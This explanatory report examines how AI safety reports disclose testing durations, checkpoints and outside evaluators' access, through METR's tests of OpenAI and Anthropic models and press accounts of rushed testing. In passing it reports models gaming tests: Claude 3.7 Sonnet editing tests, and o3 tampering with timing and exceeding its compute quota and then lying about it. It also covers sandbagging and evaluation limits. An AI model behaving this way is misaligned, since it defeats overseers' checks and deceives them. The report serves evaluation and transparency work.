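# Disclosing testing durations and third-party evaluator access windows in AI safety reports

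## What a safety report can say about testing time and outside access

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Before releasing one, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise it. The developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a safety report that some companies call a model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, summarises the pre-deployment evaluations area by area.

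Many developers also let outside organisations test the model. These evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming; SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says outside testing can confirm a developer's safety claims and add independent methods and expertise.

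The weight a reader should give an outside test depends on its conditions. If one evaluator had a near-final model for a month, another had an early version for a week, and both reported finding no dangerous ability, the first finding is much stronger evidence. Developers often don't disclose these conditions. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of public statements on the subject, reports that many models went through outside tests of undisclosed length.

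### From checkpoint to system card

While training a model, the developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints or snapshots. Late in training, the developer is still teaching the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests, so a checkpoint from three weeks before release can differ from the released model. Internal teams can test each checkpoint in turn, but external evaluators often see only one or two, when the company already has a release date in mind.

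OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company works with outside evaluators. They sign non-disclosure agreements, then get access to early checkpoints, some of the company's own results and, where the test calls for it, versions of the model with fewer safeguards. They apply their own methods, and OpenAI puts a summary of the findings in the system card. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published, outside experts instead spent several weeks reviewing the company's method for estimating worst-case misuse, and did not repeat the experiments themselves. A system card that only names an outside organisation therefore doesn't show whether that organisation ran the model.

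A system card can also change after release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised its alignment section six days later.

### Access window, testing time and lead time

The access window runs from the day an evaluator can first use the model to the day access ends or the developer releases the model. Active testing time is the part of that window the evaluator spends running and analysing tests. "Access seven days before launch" gives only the length of the window, and miclchen warns readers not to mistake it for seven days of evaluation. The seven days may include a weekend, the connection may fail at first, or the developer may swap in a newer checkpoint halfway through. The evaluator also has to stop testing early enough to check the results and write them up before launch.

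In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimate that their lightest, fully automated tests take a few days to run, and that the whole process, including quality checks and reporting, takes one to two weeks. The paper dates from before February 2025, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute.

Lead time is the period between the developer receiving the evaluator's results and releasing the model. The findings can influence the release only during that period. An evaluator who reports the day before a launch can still affect the wording of the system card, but hardly the model or its safeguards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state how long their own teams had to consider the results before deployment.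 In their sample answer, about an invented model, testing was over by 23 December, the team weighed the results from 1 to 15 January, and the company released the model on 25 January. A reader can work out from these dates that the release came at least 33 days after the last test and that the team had two weeks to deliberate.

The unit also matters because business days exclude weekends. The European benchmark of twenty business days spans four calendar weeks, whereas twenty calendar days contain only 14 or 15 business days.

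### What a longer window buys

Evaluators rarely get a sound result from their first run. They work in rounds and spend much of each round on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and agent software (a program around the model that lets it act step by step, for instance by running commands on a computer). NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends alternating small debugging runs with larger ones until the evaluators trust the set-up. Between runs, evaluators read transcripts of failed attempts to work out whether the model or the test was at fault, then fix the problems they find and try again.

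An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the access window matters. Suppose set-up and write-up take 2 days in total, and each round of running tests, finding faults and fixing them takes another 2. A 7-day window leaves 5 days for testing, enough for 2 full rounds. A 20-day window leaves 18 days, enough for 9. The longer window is less than three times as long but allows more than four times as many rounds, because set-up and write-up take up a smaller share of it.

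The gap is wider still if the evaluators follow another piece of advice from NAAIMES. They should refine prompts and settings on one part of the questions and take the reported scores from another part, which they leave alone until the refining is over. That uses up the last round:

| Working days in the window | Days left after set-up and write-up | Full rounds | Rounds for corrections before the final run |
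|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (a calendar week without its weekend) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 18 | 9 | 8 |

In the five-day case, any fault in the set-up on the first day goes straight into the published result.

Early rounds tend to expose broken tools. For example, the model may issue a sensible command in a format the agent software cannot read, which the scoring program counts as a failure. Other rounds deal with weak prompts that lead the model to misread an instruction or refuse a question it could have answered. Once the set-up works, further rounds enlarge the sample, so the score depends less on luck. Real rounds are less regular than the invented ones, and later ones probably yield less than early ones. A large team can also run several in parallel.

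Evaluators can also gain time by preparing. UK AISI writes, reviews and approves its experiments, and drafts the report, before it receives the model. If preparation cut the overhead in the example from two days to one, evaluators could fit three rounds into the 7-day window. But they can't finalize prompts and tool settings until they have the model.

A short access window is most limiting when the first tests find something worrying. Under the AI Security Institute's tiered plan, a worrying result in the automated tests leads to one or two weeks of manual elicitation and some probing by experts. If that also raises concern, or the jump in ability is large, experts work for several more weeks. An evaluator with one week of access may find a worrying result and have no time to follow it up.

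### Why "nothing found" depends more on time

If a model genuinely completes a dangerous task once, the evaluators have shown that it has the ability, however short the test was. They do have to check the success, because models sometimes find an answer online or exploit a loophole in the scoring. Extra time helps evaluators rule out such false positives, but they can start checking from a single transcript.

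The claim "no dangerous ability found" is harder to support. The model may lack the ability, or the test may have missed it because the tools were broken, the prompts were weak or there were too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a task on one attempt in ten (again an invented figure), the probability that five independent attempts all fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For thirty attempts, it is about 4%. If a faulty tool blocks every attempt, more attempts will not help until somebody finds the fault.

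McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Davidson and others that a single elicitation technique, such as training a model to use tools, can raise its scores to those of much larger models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build custom agent software or re-run what failed, and so often find only the obvious problems. They assume a constant number of staff, which is a reason to report person-hours as well as days.

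Careful evaluators state the limits of their negative results. METR found in 2024 that OpenAI's o1-preview did not exceed the best public model METR had tested, but added that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) described their joint findings on o1 as preliminary and as a partial assessment at one point in time. More testing time strengthens a negative result but does not make it proof. OpenAI noted in the September revision of its GPT-6 Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

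### The wrong checkpoint, or too little access

A month of testing is of limited use if the version tested differs too much from the one released. Earlier snapshots are often less capable than the released version, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, so a reassuring result for an early snapshot may not hold for the released version. A longer testing window can make this problem worse, because with a fixed release date, testing has to start on an older checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues concede that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators' version is too different from the released one. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the final one, but says that how to define this resemblance is an open question. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers who tested only an earlier version estimate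 how much it differs from the released one, for instance by running both on the same benchmark.

Evaluators' access also varies in depth. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some access to internals, such as seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) or fine-tuning the model (training it further) on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator see and change all of the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine depth of access with the time and background information an evaluator gets.

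Even black-box access varies a good deal. A developer may give evaluators a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Without one, evaluators can have trouble telling whether a model is unable to answer or is refusing. The developer may also share the raw chain of thought, the model's unedited written reasoning. Public users usually cannot see this reasoning, and it can show whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

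Deeper access can partly make up for short testing time, since token probabilities give more reliable statistics from fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues conclude that time and depth of access do not replace each other. Even with more time, black-box testers will struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), and evaluators with deeper access usually need more time to use it. Embedded evaluators get more time and deeper access, because they are outsiders who work inside the developer for weeks or months with access to its internal systems.

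### The seven disclosure items

Existing proposals for reporting standards cover parts of this ground. STREAM has 28 criteria, among them the version tested, the safeguards active at the time and the time for considering results, but none on how long an outside evaluator had the model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, includes access constraints, tests on earlier versions that went unreported, and a timeline from running the tests to releasing the results. To judge an outside test, a reader needs seven facts:

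1. Dates and unit of time. Start and end dates let a reader compare windows that one company counts in calendar days and another in business days.
2. Active testing time. Only this figure, ideally with person-hours, indicates how many rounds of correction the evaluators could fit in.
3. Checkpoint tested. A result for an early snapshot applies to the released model only as far as the two are alike.
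4. Depth of access. Whether the evaluators had a helpful-only model, the raw chain of thought or any internals determines which dangers they were able to detect.
5. What the developer limited or refused. A cap on queries or a rejected request can explain a gap in the findings that would otherwise look like a choice by the evaluators.
6. Lead time. Results that arrive just before launch can hardly have influenced the decision to release.
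7. Who could edit or redact the findings. If the developer has a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from the evaluator's published report, readers cannot take silence on a point to mean that the evaluators found nothing.

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, under which evaluators submit their work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

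Charnock and colleagues list reasons for developers to keep outside access short or shallow: leaks of trade secrets, the staff time needed for supervision and launch delays. A company can accept all of these reasons for limiting access and still publish the dates of the access it grants. Some companies have given such facts when asked. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI said that its longest period of outside access for Grok 4 was more than five weeks and that the deepest access was to a helpful-only or base model. It said that it capped the number of queries and that evaluators could publish after company review or possible redaction, but it did not name the evaluators. The Chinese developer Z.ai said that it set no query limits and that evaluators could publish without its approval once the model was out. The institute's entry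 for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned".

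## METR's tests of o1-preview, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, September 2024 to April 2025

METR's *Evaluation reports* lists the nonprofit's published tests with their dates. It includes reports on o1-preview (12 September 2024), GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (4 April 2025), and o3 and the smaller o4-mini (16 April 2025). METR labels all four as partnerships with the developer and takes no payment for such work. Three of the four reports came out on the day the model was released.

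### o1-preview: a week, with a weekend in it

o1-preview was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In its system card, OpenAI (2024) gives the day on which METR first had each version. An early version, o1-preview-early, came first, then o1-mini, a faster model that is strong at coding, and last o1-preview itself. METR tested until 9 September and OpenAI released the models on 12 September. With dates this exact, a reader can work out the windows in either unit (both end days count, and the working days leave out Labor Day, 2 September):

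| Version | Access from | Calendar days | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview-early | 26 August | 15 | 10 |
| o1-mini | 28 August | 13 | 8 |
| o1-preview | 3 September | 7 | 5 |

In the earlier example, which used invented figures, evaluators with five working days get one full round of testing and no chance to correct it. METR was somewhat better off because it could first adapt its tools to the early version and to o1-mini.

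METR needed practice with the models because, with basic agent software, both struggled to use tools and respond to the computer's output, and o1-preview scored below public models. METR's staff still thought the two models were better than public ones at writing code in a single step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections, so METR adapted the software to suit them. In one set-up, the new models advised other models. Another change let the agent choose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did with METR's standard software. The changes made for o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that they fixed a problem specific to o1-preview rather than making the tasks easier for every model.

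METR also tried seven tasks drawn from some of the hardest parts of AI research. The adapted agent made non-trivial progress on two of them, somewhat less than the best public model. But the speed of OpenAI's interface, which is unrelated to the model's ability, made the comparison imprecise.

METR said it could not put an upper bound on the two models' abilities because they reasoned and planned well, a small amount of work on the agent software had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR thought only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected basic limits of the model. It expected better results from more computing time per task or a little fine-tuning.

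METR's test of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, published a month earlier, gives a clearer sense of what "fixable" means. METR read about 150 failed attempts and estimated that around half could plausibly be fixed by general improvements, such as further training or better agent software, without help on the particular task. The model often jumped to conclusions that the evidence did not support. METR corrected this fault by hand in ten failed attempts, and the agent then succeeded in four of them. METR had chosen a type of failure it expected to be easy to fix, so the 40% success rate can't be generalized to all fixable failures.

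As an invented example, if an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts and half of its 60 failures are fixable, its success rate with good software could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. More runs with the same software would measure the 40% more precisely but would not narrow that range. Narrowing it requires repairing the faults and running the tasks again, and METR had five working days to do this.

OpenAI's internal review body, the Safety Advisory Group, rated both models "low" for risk from autonomous action after reviewing the company's own tests. That rating is compatible with METR's findings but firmer than any conclusion METR was willing to draw.

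METR stopped testing three days before the release, so OpenAI can't have had the complete results any earlier, though it may have heard about some findings before then.

It is also unclear which version of o1-preview METR had. OpenAI ran its own risk tests on a version it calls "near-final", and reports that the final version did better on hacking challenges in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a vulnerable system. With twelve attempts per challenge, the near-final version solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of the professional-level ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Neither solved any at the middle, collegiate level. The two versions were presumably only days or weeks apart, so late changes to a model can matter a good deal. OpenAI does not say how METR's version of 3 September compares with either.

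Several outside groups besides METR had access to various snapshots, but OpenAI gives only a shared date range for them, from early August to mid-September. Apollo Research tested the same models for scheming, and OpenAI lists no separate dates with Apollo's findings.

### How the two government institutes worded their limits on o1

OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI write in their joint report that they had a "limited period of access" before the release, but they give no dates. They do describe how they used the time, in a level of detail that few evaluators had given before.

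Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a set of practice tasks and checked the results for faults. They adjusted the prompts and test environments, then ran the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so they returned to the practice tasks, made more repairs and ran the full set again. These details help a reader judge the result, even without knowing how many days the testing took.

The institutes received an early version of the model that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so their staff gave the agent simple ways to recover from such errors. They warn that a version better optimised for tools might score higher, and that the tested version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, which also suggests that the tests underestimated the model's abilities.

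Because the testing period was limited, the institutes expect ordinary users to find techniques that improve the model's performance. They write that they could have drawn clearer conclusions from longer tests with more resources and more agent designs, and from observing the deployed model under realistic conditions.

This is a better statement of limits than a number of days alone, because it links the shortage of time to a particular kind of error and gives that error's direction. It would be better still if it included the number of days, since "limited" could mean three days or three months.

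### GPT-4.5: seven days with an earlier checkpoint

In the GPT-4.5 system card of 27 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) states that METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for 7 days. OpenAI also shared a subset of its internal test results with METR and explained how to read them. METR ran what OpenAI calls "quick experiments" on general autonomy and AI research tasks.

The main result was a time horizon of around 30 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which METR published the following month, defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a 30-minute horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person half an hour, however long the model itself works on it.

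Any fault in the test set-up that makes a capable model fail will lower its success rate and so shorten its horizon. One obvious possible fault in the GPT-4.5 test was the agent software, which METR had optimised for o1. Unlike o1, GPT-4.5 does not reason at length before it answers, and METR had found in September that software adapted to o1-preview helped other models much less. A week hardly leaves time to build and debug a new set-up for one model, so the 30-minute horizon is best read as what GPT-4.5 achieved with software designed for a different kind of model.

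METR could, however, check its result against benchmark results OpenAI had shared. Its scores placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1, which was consistent with OpenAI's results. METR described having outsiders verify a developer's internal results as a promising direction. This approach gets more out of a short window because the developer has already spent weeks on elicitation. Its weakness is that the developer chooses what to share, and OpenAI shared only a subset of its results.

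The stakes were also lower than with o1-preview. OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and that it performed below o1 on most of the company's tests for dangerous abilities. A one-week evaluation is easier to justify for a model weaker than one already on the market.

The METR passage ends with a more general caution that testing a model after its training is complete lets outsiders give only "limited safety assurances". Stronger assurances may require testing during development, testing for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and accounting for known gaps in elicitation. More days would help with the elicitation gaps but do little for testing during development, because evaluators who arrive after training can't observe it. Tests for sandbagging may require access to the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

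OpenAI doesn't specify whether the 7 days are calendar or working days. If they are calendar days, METR had about five working days, as it did with o1-preview. If they are working days, it had at least nine calendar days.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: one week, and a report after the release

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, three days before GPT-4.5. METR did most of its work on the model in a single week and published its report on 4 April, 39 days after the release. The published report came too late to inform the launch decision, although METR may have told Anthropic about its findings earlier. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had worked with "external experts", a phrase that doesn't indicate how long the work lasted. Kwa and colleagues estimated the model's time horizon at around 50 minutes, well above GPT-4.5's.

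A one-week test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could easily miss a behavior that Anthropic's own staff discovered. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model sometimes cheated at programming. It would write code that returned the exact values a test expected without solving the problem, or it would edit the test to match its own faulty output. It usually did this only after trying several honest solutions that failed. Anthropic traced the habit to reward hacking during training, meaning the model had learned to collect the reward without doing the task as intended.

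User testing had not caught this behaviour, which was rare in normal use and tended to appear only after repeated failures in particular programming settings. Anthropic found it by using automated classifiers to search the transcripts of the model's training, and added partial fixes before launch. An outside evaluator with a week and no training transcripts would have to come across the behaviour by chance, in long runs on hard tasks, so access to those transcripts was more useful here than extra days of ordinary use.

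Access to the model's written reasoning would have helped less than one might hope. Anthropic added hints that pointed to a particular answer to multiple-choice questions, then counted how often the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning when the hint had changed its answer. On average, it did so in 30% of cases on one set of questions and 19% on a harder set. It never mentioned the hint on either set when the hint was grading code that gave the answer away, which was the kind of hint most like cheating on a test. Anthropic notes that it tried only a few kinds of hint.

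### o3 and o4-mini: 15 days or three weeks

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) states that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of both models and that this work "spanned 15 days". METR's report gives the duration as three weeks.

Both figures can be right if OpenAI counted working days. Fifteen working days ending on 15 April, the day before the release, would start on 26 March and span 21 calendar days. If OpenAI meant calendar days, a period with the same end date would start on 1 April and include only 11 working days. With the invented figures used earlier, 15 working days allow six full rounds and 11 allow four.

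The arithmetic fits, but it doesn't prove that this is what happened. OpenAI does not mention working days in the METR passage of either card, and its figure for GPT-4.5, "7 days", would be an odd choice if it were counting them. The two organisations may also have measured different things. OpenAI refers to the span of METR's work, and METR could have counted from the day it received access, including days when nobody ran a test. A two-letter abbreviation or a pair of dates would have settled the matter, and I don't think either was too much to ask.

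METR's report lists limits besides time. METR had tested the models only with simple agent software, and it lacked some of the information about them that it needed to interpret the results. As with GPT-4.5, OpenAI had shared a subset of its internal results.

When the models came out, the technology news site TechCrunch wrote about METR's short testing time and compared it with the time METR had had for o1, a comparison it later corrected. METR had 7 calendar days with o1-preview itself, or 15 counting the early version, and 15 or 21 with o3, so the published dates for o1-preview, at least, do not support the idea that METR's time was shrinking. The subject was in the news because of a Financial Times report that same month. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight OpenAI staff and outside testers spoke in that report of having "just days"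 for evaluations.

### What METR found in o3

METR put the time horizon at about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini, above every other public model and above METR's own projection from earlier trends. Its figure for GPT-4.5, seven weeks earlier, was 30 minutes, but METR had updated its tasks in between, and OpenAI warns that the new results are not directly comparable with METR's earlier ones.

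METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of all attempts. The rate varied widely by task. One task was to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, but in 5 of 24 runs o3 tampered with the scoring instead. One method was to replace the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. METR scored successful cheating as zero.

In METR's 24 runs of this task, o3 cheated about one time in five. If that is its true rate, an evaluator with time for only five runs has a 31% chance of seeing no cheating. An evaluator who sees the high score and doesn't read the transcript may record the cheating as exceptional skill.

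METR did not think that its results showed a significant catastrophic risk, but it was more cautious about sandbagging. It had noticed no signs of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs, but these would not necessarily reveal it, and reliable detection would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning. METR repeated its reservation about "limited safety assurances" from the GPT-4.5 card in almost the same words, although it had had at least twice as long with o3. It came closer to what it wanted with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), it could use AI to review that model's reasoning and got OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances.

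OpenAI gives no durations for the other outside testers of o3. Apollo Research saw the model raise its own computing quota from 100 credits to 500, against instructions, and then lie about it to an administrator. That finding holds however long the test took. The duration matters more for Pattern Labs, a security company, which concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The model solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It failed partly because it mistook small setbacks for serious failures and abandoned its whole strategy. These failures resemble the ones METR had called fixable in 2024, so a reader would want to know how long Pattern Labs had to try to fix them.

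### The o3 of December and the o3 of April

OpenAI had first shown o3 in December 2024, four months before its release. At that presentation, which the programmer Simon Willison live-blogged, the head of the ARC Prize Foundation announced o3's scores on ARC-AGI, the foundation's set of visual puzzles. They were 75.7% at a low computing setting and 87.5% at a high one. The foundation tested the released model in April. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low setting and 53% at the medium one, on the same semi-private set of puzzles used in December.

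The research institute Epoch AI saw a similar drop on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had claimed 25% for o3, but Epoch measured about 10% for the released version, according to Gülen (2025), *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. OpenAI attributed the drop to having "tuned for speed".

Differences in computing power, rather than in the model, may explain part of each gap. "Low" may not have meant the same amount of computing per puzzle in December and April, and companies often use more computing power for their own best results than outside testers do. But the fall from 75.7% to 41% is large, and OpenAI acknowledged in its explanation that the released o3 was a different product.

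None of this shows how far METR's checkpoints were from the released model. METR tested o3 in the weeks before the launch, not in December, and its versions may have been close to the final one. Earlier snapshots are often weaker than the release, as they were with o1-preview, but the early version of o3 scored higher. Readers who don't know which checkpoint an evaluator had therefore can't be sure whether its results underestimate or overestimate the released model's capabilities.

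OpenAI's card says in general terms that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but its passage on METR mentions only earlier checkpoints. For another outside test, of risks from images, OpenAI gave the testers several checkpoints of each model and pooled the results.

### The four tests and the seven disclosure items

For the three OpenAI models, the METR passages in the system cards, together with the release dates, answer the seven questions as follows:

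| Item | o1-preview | GPT-4.5 | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and unit | Start date for each version, one end date | 7 days; no dates, type of day not given | 15 days; no dates, type of day not given |
| Active testing time | Not given | Not given | Work "spanned 15 days"; no person-hours |
| Checkpoint | Three versions, named | "An earlier checkpoint" | "Earlier checkpoints" |
| Depth of access | Not given | Model, plus some internal results | Models, plus some internal results |
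| Limited or refused | Interface speed affected one comparison | Only a subset of internal results shared | Only a subset of internal results shared |
| Lead time | At most three days after testing ended | Not given | Not given |
| Who could edit | Not given | Not given | OpenAI wrote the summary; right to edit METR's report not given |

OpenAI's o1-preview card, published in September 2024, gives four exact dates. Its two later cards each give only a number of days, so readers can calculate the lead time for o1-preview but not for the later models. The later cards give more information about what METR received besides the model.

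OpenAI labels the METR passage in the o3 card as its own summary and links to METR's full report, which revealed the difference between 15 days and three weeks. The passage on GPT-4.5 has no such label, but METR probably drafted at least part of it, because it refers to METR's tests as "our" tasks.

The week of work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a rough figure for active testing time, which the OpenAI cards lack. But the week has no start date, and the date of METR's report shows when the public learned of the results, not when Anthropic did. Anthropic could have acted on the work before the launch if METR did it before 24 February, but not if METR did it in March, when the model was already public.

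## The April 2025 report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing of its models from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the matter. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), OpenAI's staff and outside groups recently had "just days" for their evaluations, and the company was also spending less time and money on reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers got less than a week. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, released in March 2023.

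The word "days" covers both OpenAI's own teams, which can test each checkpoint in turn, and outside groups, which have to wait for access. The internal teams may have had several weeks even if one outside group had four days. It is unclear how many of the eight people worked at OpenAI and how many had tested o3 itself.

The people who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* lists the rivals as Meta, Google and xAI. Other accounts add the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had released a strong and cheap reasoning model in January 2025.

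### Who said what, and what the documents show

All the figures came from people the Financial Times did not name. One of them, who knew about the testing of o3, said testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less, and called the hurry "reckless". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes this person at length. Someone familiar with GPT-4's testing said dangerous abilities were discovered two months into it. A former technical employee, also unnamed, called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then keeps developing.

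The named sources did not give a number of days in the published accounts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that no law requires AI companies to tell the public what their models can do. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, defended the company's pace.

OpenAI's own documents bear on several of the claims:

| Claim | Who made it | What the documents show |
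|---|---|---|
| Six months of testing for GPT-4 | Unnamed people | OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and tested the launch version on 10 March 2023 |
| Days for recent models, under a week for some testers | Unnamed people | METR's work on o3 "spanned 15 days"; no durations for the other outside testers of o3 |
| Tests on unfinished checkpoints | A former technical employee, unnamed | Outside assessors of o3 had early checkpoints and the final launch candidates |
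| Tests of specially trained versions only on older models | The Financial Times | The o3-mini card has one result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o and, according to The Decoder, none for newer models |

The dates in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fit the claim of six months, since OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. But those experts worked with early versions and precursors of the launch version. OpenAI gives a date for only one internal test of the launch version, four days before the release. Much of the six months therefore went into versions that the public never used, which is the practice the former employee criticised in 2025.

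This makes the contrast between six months and a few days less stark than it looks. The longer figure covers the whole testing campaign, including early versions, while the shorter one may cover only the last stage for some testers. METR's time with o3 is a fairer comparison because METR also had earlier checkpoints. Its 15 days of access (three weeks by METR's own count) are still a small fraction of six months. The documents therefore support a large fall in outside testing time, at least for METR, but don't confirm that anyone had less than a week.

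### What OpenAI replied, and what a reader could check

OpenAI did not deny that testing had become shorter. It said it had automated some tests and could therefore finish sooner. Heidecke said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The o3 system card confirms that OpenAI automated some of its safety testing. It describes a program, which OpenAI calls an autograder, that judged the model's answers to requests for harmful content. The card also gives a score for each type of request. To show that automation explains the shorter testing time, OpenAI would have to publish how long the same tests took before and after the change.

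OpenAI also said that it had tested its models for catastrophic risks and added safeguards against them. Shorter testing could be nearly as safe if the company focused on the gravest dangers and saved time elsewhere. The o3 card lists the three areas that OpenAI tracks for severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the "High" threshold in any of them. Readers can check what OpenAI tested in these areas and how the models scored, but they can't tell from the scores whether staff spent more hours on these areas than on other risks.

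OpenAI said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the versions it released. This would be the easiest of its replies to prove, because it could run both on the same tests and publish the scores side by side. It had done so seven months earlier for o1-preview's hacking challenges, and the final version scored well above the "near-final" one. That one comparison doesn't settle the matter for o3, but it is a reason to ask for both scores.

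A separate criticism concerned tests on specially trained versions of a model. To find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers can fine-tune it on relevant material and then measure what it can do. This takes custom datasets, computing time and outside experts, so it's hard to fit into a few days. OpenAI answered that there is no agreed standard for this kind of test, that it follows best practice and that it documents its methods openly.

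Four days after the newspaper's story, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it tests for severe risks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, who pointed out that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, although he was happy with the update overall. His testimony is the most useful in the affair because he gave his name and anyone can check his claim by comparing the two versions of the policy.

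The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Readers therefore had no way to check the company's replies for that model.

### The GPT-4o launch and later complaints

The Washington Post had reported rushed testing at OpenAI in July 2024, before the Financial Times did. Its article was about GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May that year. According to Windows Central's summary of the article, the safety team had little time for its tests, and the company sent out invitations to the launch party before the team ran them. "We basically failed at the process," one source said.

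OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published after the Post's story, describes a much longer effort. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, tested various snapshots of the model from early March to late June 2024.

The two accounts are consistent. GPT-4o launched roughly ten weeks into the red teamers' sixteen weeks of work, and much of that work concerned the model's ability to hold spoken conversations, which OpenAI released later than its text features. The Post's sources were describing the safety team's own tests before the May launch. A reader who saw only the dates in the card might wrongly conclude that GPT-4o had been tested for nearly four months before anyone could use it.

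Complaints about short testing time have since spread beyond one company. In July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers had far less time than before with unreleased models, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article names neither the testers nor the developers, so readers can't match the complaint to a model or a system card. The testers' baseline was also shorter, at weeks rather than the months cited by the Financial Times' sources.

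The testers also often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped the number of requests. Reporting the access period in days would not reveal these limits. Suppose a test has 200 tasks, the evaluators want ten attempts at each, and every attempt takes 500 requests, for a total of one million. At 100 requests a minute, the test needs about seven days of uninterrupted running. If four groups share the same allowance equally, it needs about 28 days.

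Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short and access is limited because developers let outsiders in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. This may also be why people who complain about testing time rarely give their names. Published testing dates are more valuable because testers who depend on a company's goodwill can't easily correct the record.

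### How long developers test their own models

OpenAI's published figures for METR let outsiders debate the length of METR's tests, but the company discloses less about how long its own tests took. The o3 card's sections on refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and bias give methods and scores but no dates. The GPT-4 report gives only one date, in March 2023.

Readers can sometimes work out the minimum time a developer had a model available for testing by comparing two documents. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August that its upcoming model Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September, so its staff had some version of the model to test at least 27 days before the card came out.

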